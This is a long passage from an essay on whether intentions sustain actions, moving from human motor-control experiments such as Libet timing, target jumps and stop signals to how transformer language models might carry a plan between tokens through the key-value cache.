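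### Where the dispute stands

Libet's measurements have held up well, since Schurger and Fried both found the urge to move at about the time he reported. His interpretation is more disputed, because many researchers now place the decision close to the movement and think the early readiness potential comes before it. *Probing for intentions*, a 2025 paper by Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, still describes the signal's role in starting an action as contested. It reports that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move, which rules out the simple account that the signal is just conscious preparation. This finding doesn't decide between the two main rival views, because Libet thought the early activity was unconscious and the accumulator theorists think it isn't a decision at all.

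One worry about W is that people may work it out afterwards, partly from how the movement felt. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, altered that feeling and found no effect, though a larger alteration might still have one. *Decoding time from space*, a 2026 review of experiments with rotating clocks, notes that Libet believed the mind refers sensations back in time, so that people experience a touch about half a second late but date it to when it happened. If this is right, the time people report for an urge may also differ from the time they begin to feel it.

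Researchers also disagree about what they are timing. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) notes that psychologists have no agreed definition of volition. It cites a proposal that an action is volitional to the extent that the person is conscious of it and it is spontaneous, free of immediate external triggers, and directed at a goal or responsive to reasons. Most experiments examine only one of these features. Participants in Libet's task act spontaneously but for almost no reason, while those in the charity task act for reasons but with little spontaneity.

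### What a starting time leaves open

Even if all this were settled, and we knew that a proximal intention to flex the wrist begins exactly 200 milliseconds before the muscles become active, we could not tell from its starting time whether the intention sustains the movement or only starts it and then ends.

The accumulator model can't help us choose between them, because it ends at the threshold. In the simulations, Schurger and colleagues reset the activity to zero after each crossing and began the next trial. Fried's recordings continue into the movement, but the results are mixed. Some neurons that had sped up before W kept firing fast for several hundred milliseconds after it, past the key press, while others slowed sharply around W or once the finger had moved. But a neuron that keeps firing during a movement may not contribute to it, just as John's motor representation contributed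 nothing while the cramps lowered him to his knee. To find out whether a state sustains a movement, researchers have to change the state, or what the person is aiming at, after the movement has started and see whether the movement changes too.

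## Experiments on what steers a human movement once it has begun

The easiest way to change what someone is aiming at during a movement is to move the target. In a target-jump experiment, a person reaches for an object or a spot of light, and the researchers shift it just as her hand starts moving. If her hand changes course, they can investigate what caused the change.

### Targets that jump

Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod (1991), in *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, asked people to grasp an object that sometimes jumped as the reach began. Participants had to correct the reach and call out "Tah!" when they noticed the jump. The researchers timed the start of the correction from the hand's acceleration, which peaked at 107 milliseconds when the object jumped and at 120 milliseconds when it did not move. The call came 420 milliseconds after the jump,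 more than 300 milliseconds after the correction had begun.

Doing two things at once did not cause the delay. People called out just as late when they only watched the object jump, and corrected just as early when they didn't have to call out. But it takes time to produce a syllable, so they must have noticed the jump before 420 milliseconds. Other experiments have found slower corrections. *Investigating the Speed and Accuracy of Human Movement Corrections* (2025) reports average correction times of 212 milliseconds for targets people could see and 128 milliseconds for targets they located through the body's sense of position. The gap between correction and awareness may therefore be smaller than 300 milliseconds, but it is unlikely to be zero, because people also correct for jumps they never notice.

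A correction that comes before awareness can still serve the person's intention, as when she means to grasp an object and her hand goes to where the object is. In *An 'automatic pilot' for the hand in human posterior parietal cortex*, Pisella and colleagues (2000) tested what happens when the correction conflicts with the intention. Two groups of six people pointed quickly at a green spot, which jumped left or right on a fifth of the trials. The experimenters told one group to follow the spot if it jumped, and the other to stop at once without touching the screen. The second group still touched the spot's new position on 9 per cent of the jump trials. They realised their mistake as soon as they had made it, and it frustrated them.

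People who were supposed to stop still followed the spot in nine per cent of cases. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because careless mistakes would have occurred at every speed, and these came almost entirely in movements that lasted between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Shorter movements ended before anything could correct them. In movements of 200 to 240 milliseconds, the two groups corrected equally often, although their instructions were opposite. After 240 milliseconds the instructions began to make a difference, and by about 300 the people who were supposed to stop no longer followed the spot.

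Two more groups saw a red spot and a green spot and had to point at the green one. Sometimes the colours swapped, which moved the target exactly as far as before, but people told to stop did not follow it. People told to follow it could, but their movements took longer. The fast correction seems to depend on where a thing is, while a slower process works out which thing the person now has to touch.

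I.G., a 29-year-old woman, had stroke damage on both sides of her brain in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that links vision to movement. She saw the jumps and could stop her hand as quickly as anyone else. She never followed the spot when she was supposed to stop, and when she was supposed to follow it, she mostly made slow corrections. Healthy participants said that redirecting the hand took less concentration than stopping it, but I.G. found stopping easier because she had to work out which way the spot had gone before she could change direction. She seems to have lost the fast process and kept the deliberate one, though her damage was too extensive to show exactly where the fast process takes place.

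### A false view of the hand

Researchers can also leave the target unchanged and mislead people about their own movement. In Fourneret and Jeannerod's *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects* (1998), 13 people drew lines straight ahead of them on a tablet. A mirror hid their drawing hand and reflected the line from a computer screen. On some trials the computer tilted this line by 2 to 10 degrees, so people had to steer to one side to make it look straight.

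The participants did this consistently, but when the researchers asked them which way their hands had gone, they greatly underestimated how far they had steered. Nine of them misjudged the direction, and only four gave answers on the correct side. They did no better when they answered by drawing the direction with their eyes closed.

Searle thought that an intention in action specifies how a movement is made as well as its goal. The participants intended to draw a straight line but were unaware of the sideways movement they made to do it. Searle could say that their intentions in action specified that movement unconsciously, but then the experience of acting would be a poor guide to what those intentions contain.

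People may have more access to their corrections than this suggests. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021) had 31 people use a joystick to move a cursor straight to a target. On 79 per cent of trials the computer rotated the cursor's path, by about 20 degrees on average. After each trial, people said whether there had been a rotation and how sure they were. They noticed about two-thirds of the rotations, and also corrected for the ones they missed. When they said there had been no rotation, they were less sure the further the cursor had strayed. On a scale where 1 means that confidence ratings reflect all the information behind an answer, they scored 0.96 for "no" answers and 0.99 for "yes" answers. So a person can fail to notice a deviation and still have some information about it. But people gave their ratings after the movement,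 and this information might not have helped steer their hands.

### Prediction and comparison

When a hand moves fast, sensory signals about its position are out of date by the time they can affect the movement. If the hand is travelling at a metre a second and the signals take a tenth of a second, the position they indicate is ten centimetres behind the hand. Many theories of movement therefore include a *forward model*, a process in the motor system that uses a copy of each command to the muscles to predict where the hand will be and what the movement will look and feel like. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014) explain in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* that the system compares these predictions with sensory feedback and adjusts the movement to reduce any discrepancy.

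In a simple version with one dimension, the system estimates the hand's position as

estimate = predicted position + K × (sensed position − expected sensed position)

where K, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the senses. Suppose the target is 30 centimetres away. The forward model puts the hand at 20 centimetres now, and predicts that the delayed signals should place it at 12. They place it at 11. If K is 0.4, the estimate is 20 + 0.4 × (11 − 12) = 19.6 centimetres, so the hand has 10.4 centimetres to go. The target then jumps to 33 centimetres. The remaining distance becomes 13.4, and the next command changes to match. (The numbers are invented.) Nobody has to notice anything for this to happen.

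Adams and Mele's thermostat makes only one comparison, between the actual temperature and the setting, but here there are two. The first compares prediction with sensation to estimate the hand's position, and the second compares that position with the goal. An intention could supply the goal in either of two ways, and the comparisons would be calculated the same way in both. The motor system may store its own copy of the goal when the movement begins, in which case the corrections would continue even if the intention disappeared. Or the stored goal may keep depending on the intention, so that dropping the intention would remove the goal as well.

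Interfering with the brain during a reach shows at least that some state representing the goal is active during the movement. Tunik, Frey and Grafton (2005), in *Virtual lesions of the anterior intraparietal area disrupt goal-dependent on-line adjustments*, applied magnetic pulses to a small part of the parietal cortex within 65 milliseconds of a change in the object a person was reaching for. The pulses disrupted grip size when the task depended on grip size, and forearm rotation when it depended on rotation, but the hand still travelled to the object normally. This is close to the test for a sustaining state, since the researchers disturbed a process partway through and the movement changed in a way that depended on the goal. That process may belong entirely to the motor system, though, so Mele could not simply call it a proximal intention.

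### Cancelling a movement

Psychologists use the *stop-signal task* to study how people cancel actions. A person presses a key as fast as she can whenever a go signal appears. On a minority of trials, a second signal soon follows, and she must try not to press. She usually succeeds if the delay between the signals is short and fails if it is long.

Gordon Logan and William Cowan explained this pattern in 1984 with a race model. The go signal starts one process and the stop signal starts another, each runs at its own speed without affecting the other, and whichever finishes first decides what happens. She presses the key in spite of the stop signal if

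go time < delay + stop time

A successful stop leaves no movement to time, but researchers can use the model to work out how long stopping took. Suppose the stop signal comes 200 milliseconds after the go signal, and a participant fails to stop on 40 per cent of these trials. The stop process must then finish at the time by which she would ordinarily have made 40 per cent of her responses. If that is 420 milliseconds after the go signal, stopping took her 220 milliseconds. Estimates for healthy adults are often a little over 200 milliseconds, roughly the same as the point of no return in the game against the computer.

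People can still stop a movement after it has visibly started. Healthy people and I.G. could both stop a pointing movement of about 260 milliseconds partway through, but not when it was about to finish.

The model's assumption that the two processes run independently is doubtful. *Stopping eyes and hands* tested this assumption with people who trained over several sessions to move their eyes, raise a forearm, or do both towards a target on the left or right. It reports evidence that the processes are not independent, and that inhibition in the brain is separate from inhibition closer to the muscles. The calculated stop time may therefore be only approximate.

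The race model treats stopping as a process of its own. In the model, the go process runs to the end unless the stop process overtakes it, so dropping the intention to move would not be enough to stop the movement. Striemer, Hudson and Hassall (2026), in *Electrophysiological measures of response inhibition during "automatic" online reach corrections*, found something similar when the target of a reach jumped. They recorded the brain activity of 34 people and found that two signals associated with inhibition were larger when people had to follow the jump than when they had to ignore it. They suggest that people must inhibit the first movement before they can start the correction.

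This is weak evidence against a sustaining intention. The stop time may include the time a person takes to give up the intention to press the key, and the two brain signals also accompany other kinds of mental control. The task also gives every participant a reason to inhibit the key press, and none of them starts to press a key and then simply stops wanting to.

### Stimulated and damaged brains

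Electrical stimulation of the brain can produce either the experience of intending to move or an actual movement without the other. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. When the right inferior parietal cortex was stimulated, patients felt a strong intention and desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. When the left inferior parietal cortex was stimulated, they felt an intention to move their lips and talk. A stronger current made them believe they had made these movements, although their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, made their mouths and limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved. Penfield's patients, by contrast, knew that their limbs had moved.

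Forward models could explain what the patients reported. National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* describes the parietal cortex as predicting what an action would feel like. If the current set off such a prediction, a weak prediction might feel like being about to move and a strong one like having moved. In that case, what the patients described as an intention had no executive role, because it produced no movement. Mele would also want to know whether they had settled on moving or only felt an urge to move. The Psychologist's report on the study adds that stimulating the supplementary motor area also produces an urge to move, so the feeling has at least two sources.

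Neither result directly tests whether an intention sustains a movement, because no patient formed an intention and then carried it out. *Selective Inhibition of Volitional Hand Movements* (Desmurget, Richard and colleagues, 2018) comes closer, reporting that stimulation of another part of the parietal cortex inhibited voluntary hand movements. The stimulation may have removed the intention, or it may have blocked the motor commands while the person still intended to move.

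In *anarchic hand syndrome*, a patient's hand reaches for things and handles them against her wishes. She knows that the hand is hers but disowns what it does, and may have to restrain it with the other hand. Unlike in a spasm, the hand shapes itself to the object and closes on it, so the motor system is presumably predicting and correcting these unintended movements in the usual way. Her case is almost the reverse of the climber's, because he intended a movement that he did not control.

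*Utilisation behaviour* looks similar but is harder to interpret. In 1983, François Lhermitte described patients with frontal lobe damage who used objects he put in front of them, though he had not asked them to. A patient already wearing glasses might put a second pair on top of the first. Patients like these usually show no concern about what they do, so seeing the glasses may have given the patient a proximal intention to put them on, or it may have set off a practised movement that he had no reason to object to. In a preliminary test, Pisella and colleagues found that another patient with frontal damage followed the jumping spot on every trial when she should have stopped, although she could repeat the instruction to stop throughout.

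Their explanation is that the frontal lobes normally suppress automatic responses, and that healthy people fail to suppress them only when they have too little time. If so, an intention contributes to an ordinary movement partly by preventing other movements.

### A goal that the motor system pursues alone

These experiments are good evidence that an intention gives the motor system a goal and then plays no further role. Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that the motor system can represent an outcome such as grasping, not just joint angles. Some of its activity is the same whether someone grasps an object with ordinary pliers, which close when the hand closes, or with reverse pliers, which close when the hand opens. So the motor system can have the goal it needs for its corrections without help from the intention.

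When people had been told to stop if the spot moved, their hand briefly continued toward its new position, even though they intended to stop. During that time, the goal guiding the hand conflicted with the person's intention. The same conflict occurs in people with an anarchic hand, but it lasts longer.

People can also plan in a way that gives up some control in advance. Mylopoulos and Pacherie discuss Peter Gollwitzer's *implementation intentions*, which link an action to a cue. For example, someone might plan to take her pills when the kettle boils, and the boiling kettle then triggers the action automatically. If people can give up control over the start of an action this way, they could also give up control over the rest of it.

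A defender of this view can still say that people act intentionally, because the person's intention determines which goal the motor system pursues, and that goal shapes the movement until it ends. That would satisfy the weaker reading of Searle's continuous efficacy condition, which requires only an unbroken causal chain.

### An intention that continues to matter

The best evidence on the other side begins with experiments showing that people's intentions affect even their fast corrections. Cameron, Cressman and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive constraint on the 'automatic pilot' for the hand*, found that the hand deviated less towards a target that jumped when people had to ignore the jump than when they had to follow it or stop. Striemer, Yukovsky and Goodale (2010), in *Can intention override the "automatic pilot"?*, found fewer corrections when people had to reach for the target's original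 position, though some remained. *Visually-updated hand state estimates modulate the proprioceptive reflex* reports that an instruction to move in the opposite direction to a jump weakened the quick visual response but did not change the stretch reflex, a muscle's automatic resistance to being stretched, so the instruction did not weaken reflexes in general.

More recent results show the same limited influence. In *Can you learn not to respond to irrelevant motion* (Brenner, de Jonge and colleagues, 2025), 36 people tapped a moving target while 500 background dots suddenly began to drift. Their hands followed the dots after about a tenth of a second. This response shrank over the first few hundred trials but never disappeared, and people kept correcting their movements when the target itself jumped. Striemer and Otte (2024) found in *"Automatic" online corrections during a reaching task are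 associated with individual differences* that, among 80 people, those who made more unintended corrections also rated their own attention and self-control as worse.

However, people knew their instructions before they began to move, so an intention could have set the strength of the corrections in advance and then disappeared. *Are online corrections to visual targets really a distinct class of movement?* (2025) supports this kind of explanation. Muscles began to respond 80 milliseconds after a target jumped, whether people had to follow it, stop or ignore it, and the response was only somewhat weaker when they had to stop or ignore it. Muscles also took 80 milliseconds to respond when people began a reach from rest. The paper concludes that one control system produces both starts and corrections, and that the demands of the task can set it beforehand.

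An experiment that gave people a second task seems to offer better evidence of an influence during the movement. McIntosh, Mulroue and Brockmole (2010), in *How automatic is the hand's automatic pilot?*, had people reach while keeping track of a series of sounds. The extra task made it harder to suppress corrections, but did not affect how often people corrected when they had to follow the target or stop. So suppression takes mental effort, which fits the view that the intention must stay active during the movement. But people might use that effort to prepare for each reach, so the result does not rule out advance setting either.

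The slower corrections are harder to explain in that way. When the colours swapped, the fast process did not redirect the hand. People changed course because they were still trying to touch green, and they had to apply that aim to what they now saw. I.G. had to do the same for nearly every correction. If they were following a stored rule to go to the green spot, that rule was present during the reach, directed the hand because of what it specified, and produced a correction when the scene changed. It therefore did most of what we wanted a proximal intention to do.

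Where this kind of control begins depends partly on definitions. Prochazka and colleagues (2000) disagreed about whether science can separate reflexes from voluntary behaviour. Some equated voluntary behaviour with behaviour that is conscious and can be suppressed, which would put most everyday movements between the two. Others thought both were interactions between sensation and movement that differed only in complexity.

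The timing still supports a division between the two views. For roughly the first quarter of a second after something changes, the motor system can pursue a goal that the person has already abandoned. After that, her intention can redirect or stop the hand. This timing is compatible with Mele's view if an intention can sustain an action through a motor system that controls the movement from moment to moment. It also fits the speed limit on proximal intentions that Pacherie defends in *The phenomenology of action* (2008). It does not fit the view that an intention must directly control the hand at every instant.

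None of these experiments removes a person's intention during a movement while leaving everything else unchanged, so they do not prove that a reach depends on the intention when nothing goes wrong. The case that intentions sustain actions is stronger for longer actions. The Channel swimmer, for example, climbs aboard the boat if she gives up her intention.

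## What a language model carries from one word to the next

The Channel swimmer's intention can keep her going because she has it for the whole swim. A language model writes one token at a time, so a plan can sustain the model's writing in the same way only if some of the plan lasts from one token to the next. Whether any of it can last depends on the model's design, and nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

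### How a transformer writes a line

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet and let them write the second. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", a version of Alibaba's open model Qwen-3 wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". With a full stop and a line break, the second line is eight tokens long if we count each word as one token. (Models often split rarer words, such as "flickers", into pieces.)

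Suppose the model has reached "shadows" and must produce the next token. It first turns every token so far, including those in the first line, into a list of numbers. A token's place in the sequence is called its position. The model passes the numbers at each position through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer changes them. An *internal state* is the list of numbers at one position after one layer. In a small version of Google's Gemma 3, each internal state contains 2,560 numbers.

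Each layer first uses *attention* to bring in information from earlier positions. The state at "shadows" yields a query, and every position up to and including "shadows" has a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The better a key matches the query, the higher the score of its position, and the layer turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of a position = e^score ÷ (sum of e^score over all positions)

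If the scores were 2 for "stayed", 1 for "shadows" and 0 for "the", and we ignore the other words, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer blends the values in these proportions and adds the result to the state at "shadows", which now contains a good deal of information from "stayed". The layer then processes each position separately. *Turbo Connection* (2026) sums up the whole arrangement in a formula, which in simplified notation is

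state(i, l) = Block_l [state(0, l−1), …, state(i, l−1)]

The state at position i after layer l depends on the states after layer l − 1 at position i and all earlier positions.

At the top of the stack, the model uses the state at "shadows" to give every token in its vocabulary a score, and converts these scores into probabilities in the same way. It might give "laid" 40 per cent, "played" 25 per cent, and thousands of other tokens the rest. (These numbers are invented, as are the scores above.) A program then either *samples* a token, drawing one at random according to the probabilities, or takes the most likely one. If it picks "laid", it adds the word to the text, and "laid" enters the bottom layer at a new position. The model goes through all its layers again to produce the full stop, and once more for the line break.

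A position cannot receive information from later ones, so its states do not change when new tokens are added. Programs therefore save each position's keys and values in a *key-value cache* and calculate new ones only for the latest token.

### Up through the layers, and down through a word

In the formula, a layer can use an earlier position only as it stood after the layer below, which limits where the model can use a plan. Suppose a model has 40 layers, and a rhyme for "stayed" first appears in the output of layer 30 at the end of the first line. At every later position, layers 31 to 40 can use the rhyme through the cache, but layers 1 to 30 can't. No later position can use the output of layer 40, because there is no layer above it.

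What the model computes in its top layers reaches the bottom layers of the next step only through the sampled token. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, point out how little information a token carries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can carry at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17. The 2,560 numbers in a Gemma 3 state take up about 41,000 bits of memory, though the model may not use them all. If the program samples "laid", the lower layers of the next step receive only that token, without the information that "played" was almost as likely. Higher layers may still recover some of this information from the cache.

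*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a mistake by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Told that Fred took the day off, got out his fishing pole and drove to the bank, the model advised him on footwear for a river bank, then answered that he would very likely find a cash machine there. Earlier research on a different model, Gemma 2, suggests why. The word "bank" stayed ambiguous in that model's lower layers and came to mean a river bank only in higher layers, where the lower layers of later positions could not use the result. Mozer and colleagues say that newer models are much less prone to this mistake, but the restriction is still part of the design.

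This limit is more serious for a plan that has to change along the way. If each version of the plan depends on the previous version and the newest word, it has to appear at least one layer higher than the previous version, and eventually the model runs out of layers. McDowell's woman crossing the street keeps track of how far she has got. A transformer can't do this indefinitely by updating a running record, but often it can recount the words in the line instead. Some tracking tasks also have shortcuts that need only about log n layers for a text of n tokens, although Mozer and colleagues caution that a model may not learn them.

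### Three ways a plan could last

A plan to end the line on "laid" could last from "Hope" to "shadows" in three ways.

The model could recompute the plan at each step. It would work out from the words so far that this is a couplet, that the first line ended in "stayed", and that the second needs a rhyme. The plan would not last from one step to the next, but the model would keep arriving at it from the same words, much as someone can see what to do next in a half-finished jigsaw without remembering having started it.

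The model could instead store the plan once and reread it. Some state at the end of the first line would represent the rhyme, and later positions would use it through the cache. Hanna and Ameisen found something like this in Qwen-3, where attention near the end of the second line retrieves information about the rhyme. The storage location seems to vary between models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that one version of Gemma 3 came to rely on the line break, while a Qwen and a Llama model kept relying on the last word.

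Finally, the model could write the plan out as text, as "reasoning" models do in their notes before an answer. The plan then enters at the first layer, so every layer can use it. But the model doesn't necessarily follow it. When Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to choose a secret number, it settled on 42 in its notes, but when they guessed 42 it answered "lower". A faster version of Gemini 3 said its number was lower than 41 and then that it was higher than 70, so its answers can't have been based on one fixed number.

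Recomputing a plan is hard to distinguish from storing one because a model that recomputes its plan also uses the cache, which is the only way earlier words reach later positions. The difference is whether the earlier state supplies just the word "stayed", leaving the later position to work out what to do with it, or a stored decision to write "laid". A state that represents the sound "-ayed" as the rhyme to aim for, which is roughly what Hanna and Ameisen describe, is between these two cases.

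### Whether only the text persists

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that only the text lasts from one step to the next. They imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds she loses all memory of what she has done, and in each interval she can read the board and add one word. On their view, the key-value cache doesn't change this, because it contains only what the model would otherwise recompute from the text.

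*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the point about the cache. A model calculates the cached keys and values from its internal states by fixed rules, so it can always recalculate them. In the paper's tests, each of six models, with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), wrote the same 30 tokens with a cache as without one.

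In practice, generating text with and without a cache does not always give exactly the same results, because computers round numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, had three models solve school maths problems both ways. At the usual 16-bit precision the texts always diverged at some point, but at 32-bit precision they no longer did. This is consistent with Qasim and colleagues' proof, which assumes that the operations happen in the same order.

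Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, used these rounding differences to separate the effect of the cache from that of the text. For each of 200 difficult science questions, Lorup stopped a model partway through its reasoning and built two caches from identical text, one token by token and the other in a single pass. The continuations differed in 166 cases at 16-bit precision and in none at 32-bit precision. Lorup then chose 24 of the diverging cases and swapped the caches without changing the text. In all 24, the model continued as it had before with the same cache. In a follow-up on a later version of the model, 43 of 48 cases diverged, and the continuation followed the swapped cache in all 43.

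So the cache causes the continuation, and the text has its effect through the cache. This is not evidence of a hidden plan, because the caches differed only in rounding errors and led to almost the same number of correct answers, 93 and 95 out of 200.

Larger changes to the cache also last. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) describes steering a model's output by adding chosen numbers to its cached values, creating a cache that no text could have produced. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a single edit, made before the model starts writing, that leads it to reason in a more structured way. According to *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), other researchers gave chat models a cache from the version before chat training, and most became more harmful. None of these changes would last past the first new token if only the text persisted.

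Levy and colleagues could reply that in ordinary use, when nobody tampers with the cache, it contains no information that the model could not get from the text. This is right, apart from rounding, but it does not show that nothing persists. If a scientist could calculate the state of a woman's brain from a complete record of her past, her intention would still exist and still cause her to act. The person at the whiteboard is a poor comparison in this respect, because her thoughts disappear every ten seconds. She would be more like a transformer if she also had notes from every earlier interval that she could read but not change.

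The reply is stronger against a model that runs without a cache, because that model has to recompute its earlier states at every step. But apart from the effects of rounding, it writes the same words as it would with a cache. It would be odd if whether a model has a lasting plan depended on a memory setting that doesn't affect what it writes. With or without a cache, later tokens depend on a state at an earlier position, and researchers can test that dependence by changing the state.

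### A plan that can't be revised

A cached state that represents a rhyme could meet three of the four conditions for sustaining an action, even though it is fixed. It could be present throughout the line, affect the line, and do so because of its content. But it can't meet the fourth condition, which is to respond to departures from the plan.

However, the setting on Adams and Mele's thermostat doesn't respond to anything either, because the thermostat itself compares the setting with the temperature. In a transformer, the newest position could make the comparison, since it combines the stored rhyme with the words sampled so far. If chance produces "a" where "the" was more likely, the next step can find another way to reach "laid". (Whether a system that chooses words partly by chance can be committed to one is a further question.) The stored state could therefore meet the conditions together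 with the current computation, though not alone.

The comparison with a person is weaker for abandoned plans. Someone who drops an intention no longer has it, but a model's old state stays in the cache. Later positions can give that state almost no weight, or give more weight to a newer state that represents a different rhyme. The old state would then be like John's motor representation of kneeling while the cramps lower him, which is present but makes no difference. Finding a plan in the cache is therefore only weak evidence that the plan is still guiding the text.

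### Preparing early, on purpose or by accident

Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why a state at the end of the first line should contain anything about the end of the second. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, offer two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it is likely to help later, even though it is no use for the next token. Computing a rhyme for "stayed" before writing "Hope" might be an example. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, what the model computes for the next token happens to be useful later as well. For example, recognising that the text is a poem helps predict both a line break now and a rhyme eight tokens from now.

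Training could produce pre-caching because it adds up the errors at all positions. The error, or loss, at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. For a text with three positions, training lowers

total loss = L₁ + L₂ + L₃

The state at position 1 affects L₁ directly, and it affects L₂ and L₃ because later positions can use it through attention. Training therefore pushes the model to compute things at position 1 that lower L₂ and L₃, even if this raises L₁ somewhat. This is all Wu and colleagues mean when they say that a model prepares "deliberately".

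They tested for pre-caching with *myopic training*, which keeps the losses on later words from shaping the model's earlier states. A myopic model can still use those states, but it isn't trained to prepare them for later words. If it does worse than an ordinary model, the gap measures how much pre-caching helps.

In an artificial task designed to reward pre-caching, each position held a random number x, and the right answer was sometimes x itself and sometimes the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing sin(10x) when x appears doesn't help at that position, but it makes the later sum easy. Ordinary transformers learned to compute it early, even when only one answer in a hundred required the sum. Their loss stayed below 0.1, while the loss of myopic transformers ranged from 0.97 to 1.26. Always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26.

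The gap was much smaller with English text. A model the size of the original small GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, roughly the difference between choosing among 27 and 30 equally likely tokens. A model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, equivalent to choosing among about 206. Most of the benefit of earlier states in this model therefore came from breadcrumbs. In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

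In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary models and 3.29 for myopic ones. Part of the difference from Wu and colleagues' result may come from their version of myopic training, which seems stricter because it also stops later losses from improving how the model turns earlier states into keys and values. Wu and colleagues allowed this. The myopic models represented grammar about as well as the ordinary ones, so pre-caching must have helped with something else.

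Rofin and colleagues identified another reason why a state may contain something that isn't immediately useful. A model applies the same parameters at every position, so a calculation that training favours at one position tends to occur at others too, even where it doesn't help.

In the larger model Gemma 2, researchers removed individual features (components of internal states that often correspond to something recognisable) and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. The features that mattered mainly for later tokens often had to do with computer code and other formal structure. These features contributed less than others to predicting upcoming words from an internal state. So a future word that researchers can read in a model's internal state may well be a breadcrumb, meaning a by-product of predicting the next token.

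Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training may put little pressure on models to plan, because the text supplies the correct earlier words whatever the model would have written. If the model fails to put "an" before "accountant", it gets "an" anyway and continues from there. Reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own words, may put more pressure on it to plan. Developers now train most leading models partly in this way, so experiments on ordinary text prediction may underestimate how much those models prepare.

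Whether a state guides later text depends on what it does later, not on how training produced it. A breadcrumb, which training produces because it helps predict the very next word, could therefore guide a line as well as any other state. But an intention is supposed to have the function of bringing about what a person intends. Pre-caching gives a state something closer to such a function, because training produces the state because it helps predict later words.

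### Models that pass on more than a word

Some newer designs pass information down to the lower layers of the next step without going through the text. "Looped" transformers run the same layers several times for each token, but looping alone doesn't achieve this. Mozer and colleagues explain that looping in effect adds more layers, but each update of a plan still has to appear in a higher layer than the last.

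The Feedback Transformer of 2020 gave all its layers access to a shared memory of earlier positions, built from the output of the whole model. *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) keeps a separate memory for each layer. *Turbo Connection* adds links from higher layers to the lower layers of later tokens. *T^2MLR* (2026) carries forward states from the middle layers, where models seem to do most of their abstract reasoning. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) passes on the previous position's final state and the results of its deeper layers. Latent-thought models feed an internal state back in as input several times before taking the next token.

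These designs are harder to train. An ordinary transformer can process all the positions in a training text at once, because the text already supplies every token. If each position needs a deep state from the one before, the model has to compute that state first, so it can't process all the positions at once.

Tirosh and colleagues avoid the wait in a design they call LIFT. Along with the sampled token, LIFT passes on the probabilities of the 1,024 most likely tokens, so after "laid" the bottom layer would also receive "played" and its probability. During training, a second model already trained to predict text supplies these probabilities in advance. In one test, small models had to track the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. An ordinary two-layer transformer failed at 12 shuffles even after eight times as much training. LIFT got every case right at that length, although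 the transformer that had supplied its training probabilities was right only 3 per cent of the time. Language models with up to a billion parameters also improved with LIFT.

LIFT also counts against the argument that only the text persists. It is designed to carry a state from each step to the next, even though someone with the text could recover all of those states by running LIFT through the same tokens one at a time. For LIFT, this replay has to go step by step. If the model receives its own text in a single pass, as it would a prompt, it processes the words without the states that originally accompanied them.

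## Reading and altering planned words inside language models

If a language model has planned how a line will end, some internal state should represent the ending before the model writes the words that lead up to it. Some researchers look for such a state by reading information out of the model's internal states, often with a *probe*, a small classifier trained for the purpose. Others change an internal state and see whether the model then writes something else. The second method is more useful here, because a state can sustain an action only if it affects that action.

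### What the states contain before the words appear

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to recover whole paragraphs that a model had not yet written. They saved the internal states of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at the blank line between two paragraphs. In one method, they put these states into a copy of the model whose only input was a blank line, and generated text from it. In the other, they trained a linear map to turn the states into a numerical summary of the next paragraph, then turned the summary back into text.

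They compared the results with the paragraph the model actually wrote, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The copy scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. A model that saw only a blank line scored 0.20, one that also saw the first five tokens of the paragraph scored 0.50, and one that saw all the preceding text scored 0.82. So the states at the blank line contained about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens, mostly about its subject. The linear map produced text in the right general area 76 per cent of the time, but matched moderately specific details only 3 per cent of the time.

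The copy's writing shows that the saved states can set a topic when nothing else does. But in the original run, the model could also use the user's question and its own earlier paragraphs, which often give away what comes next, so the states at the blank line may have contributed little. Pochinkov and colleagues say that a model plans a paragraph if the paragraph's content can be decoded in advance. This definition doesn't distinguish between states that helped shape the original paragraph and states that contributed little to it.

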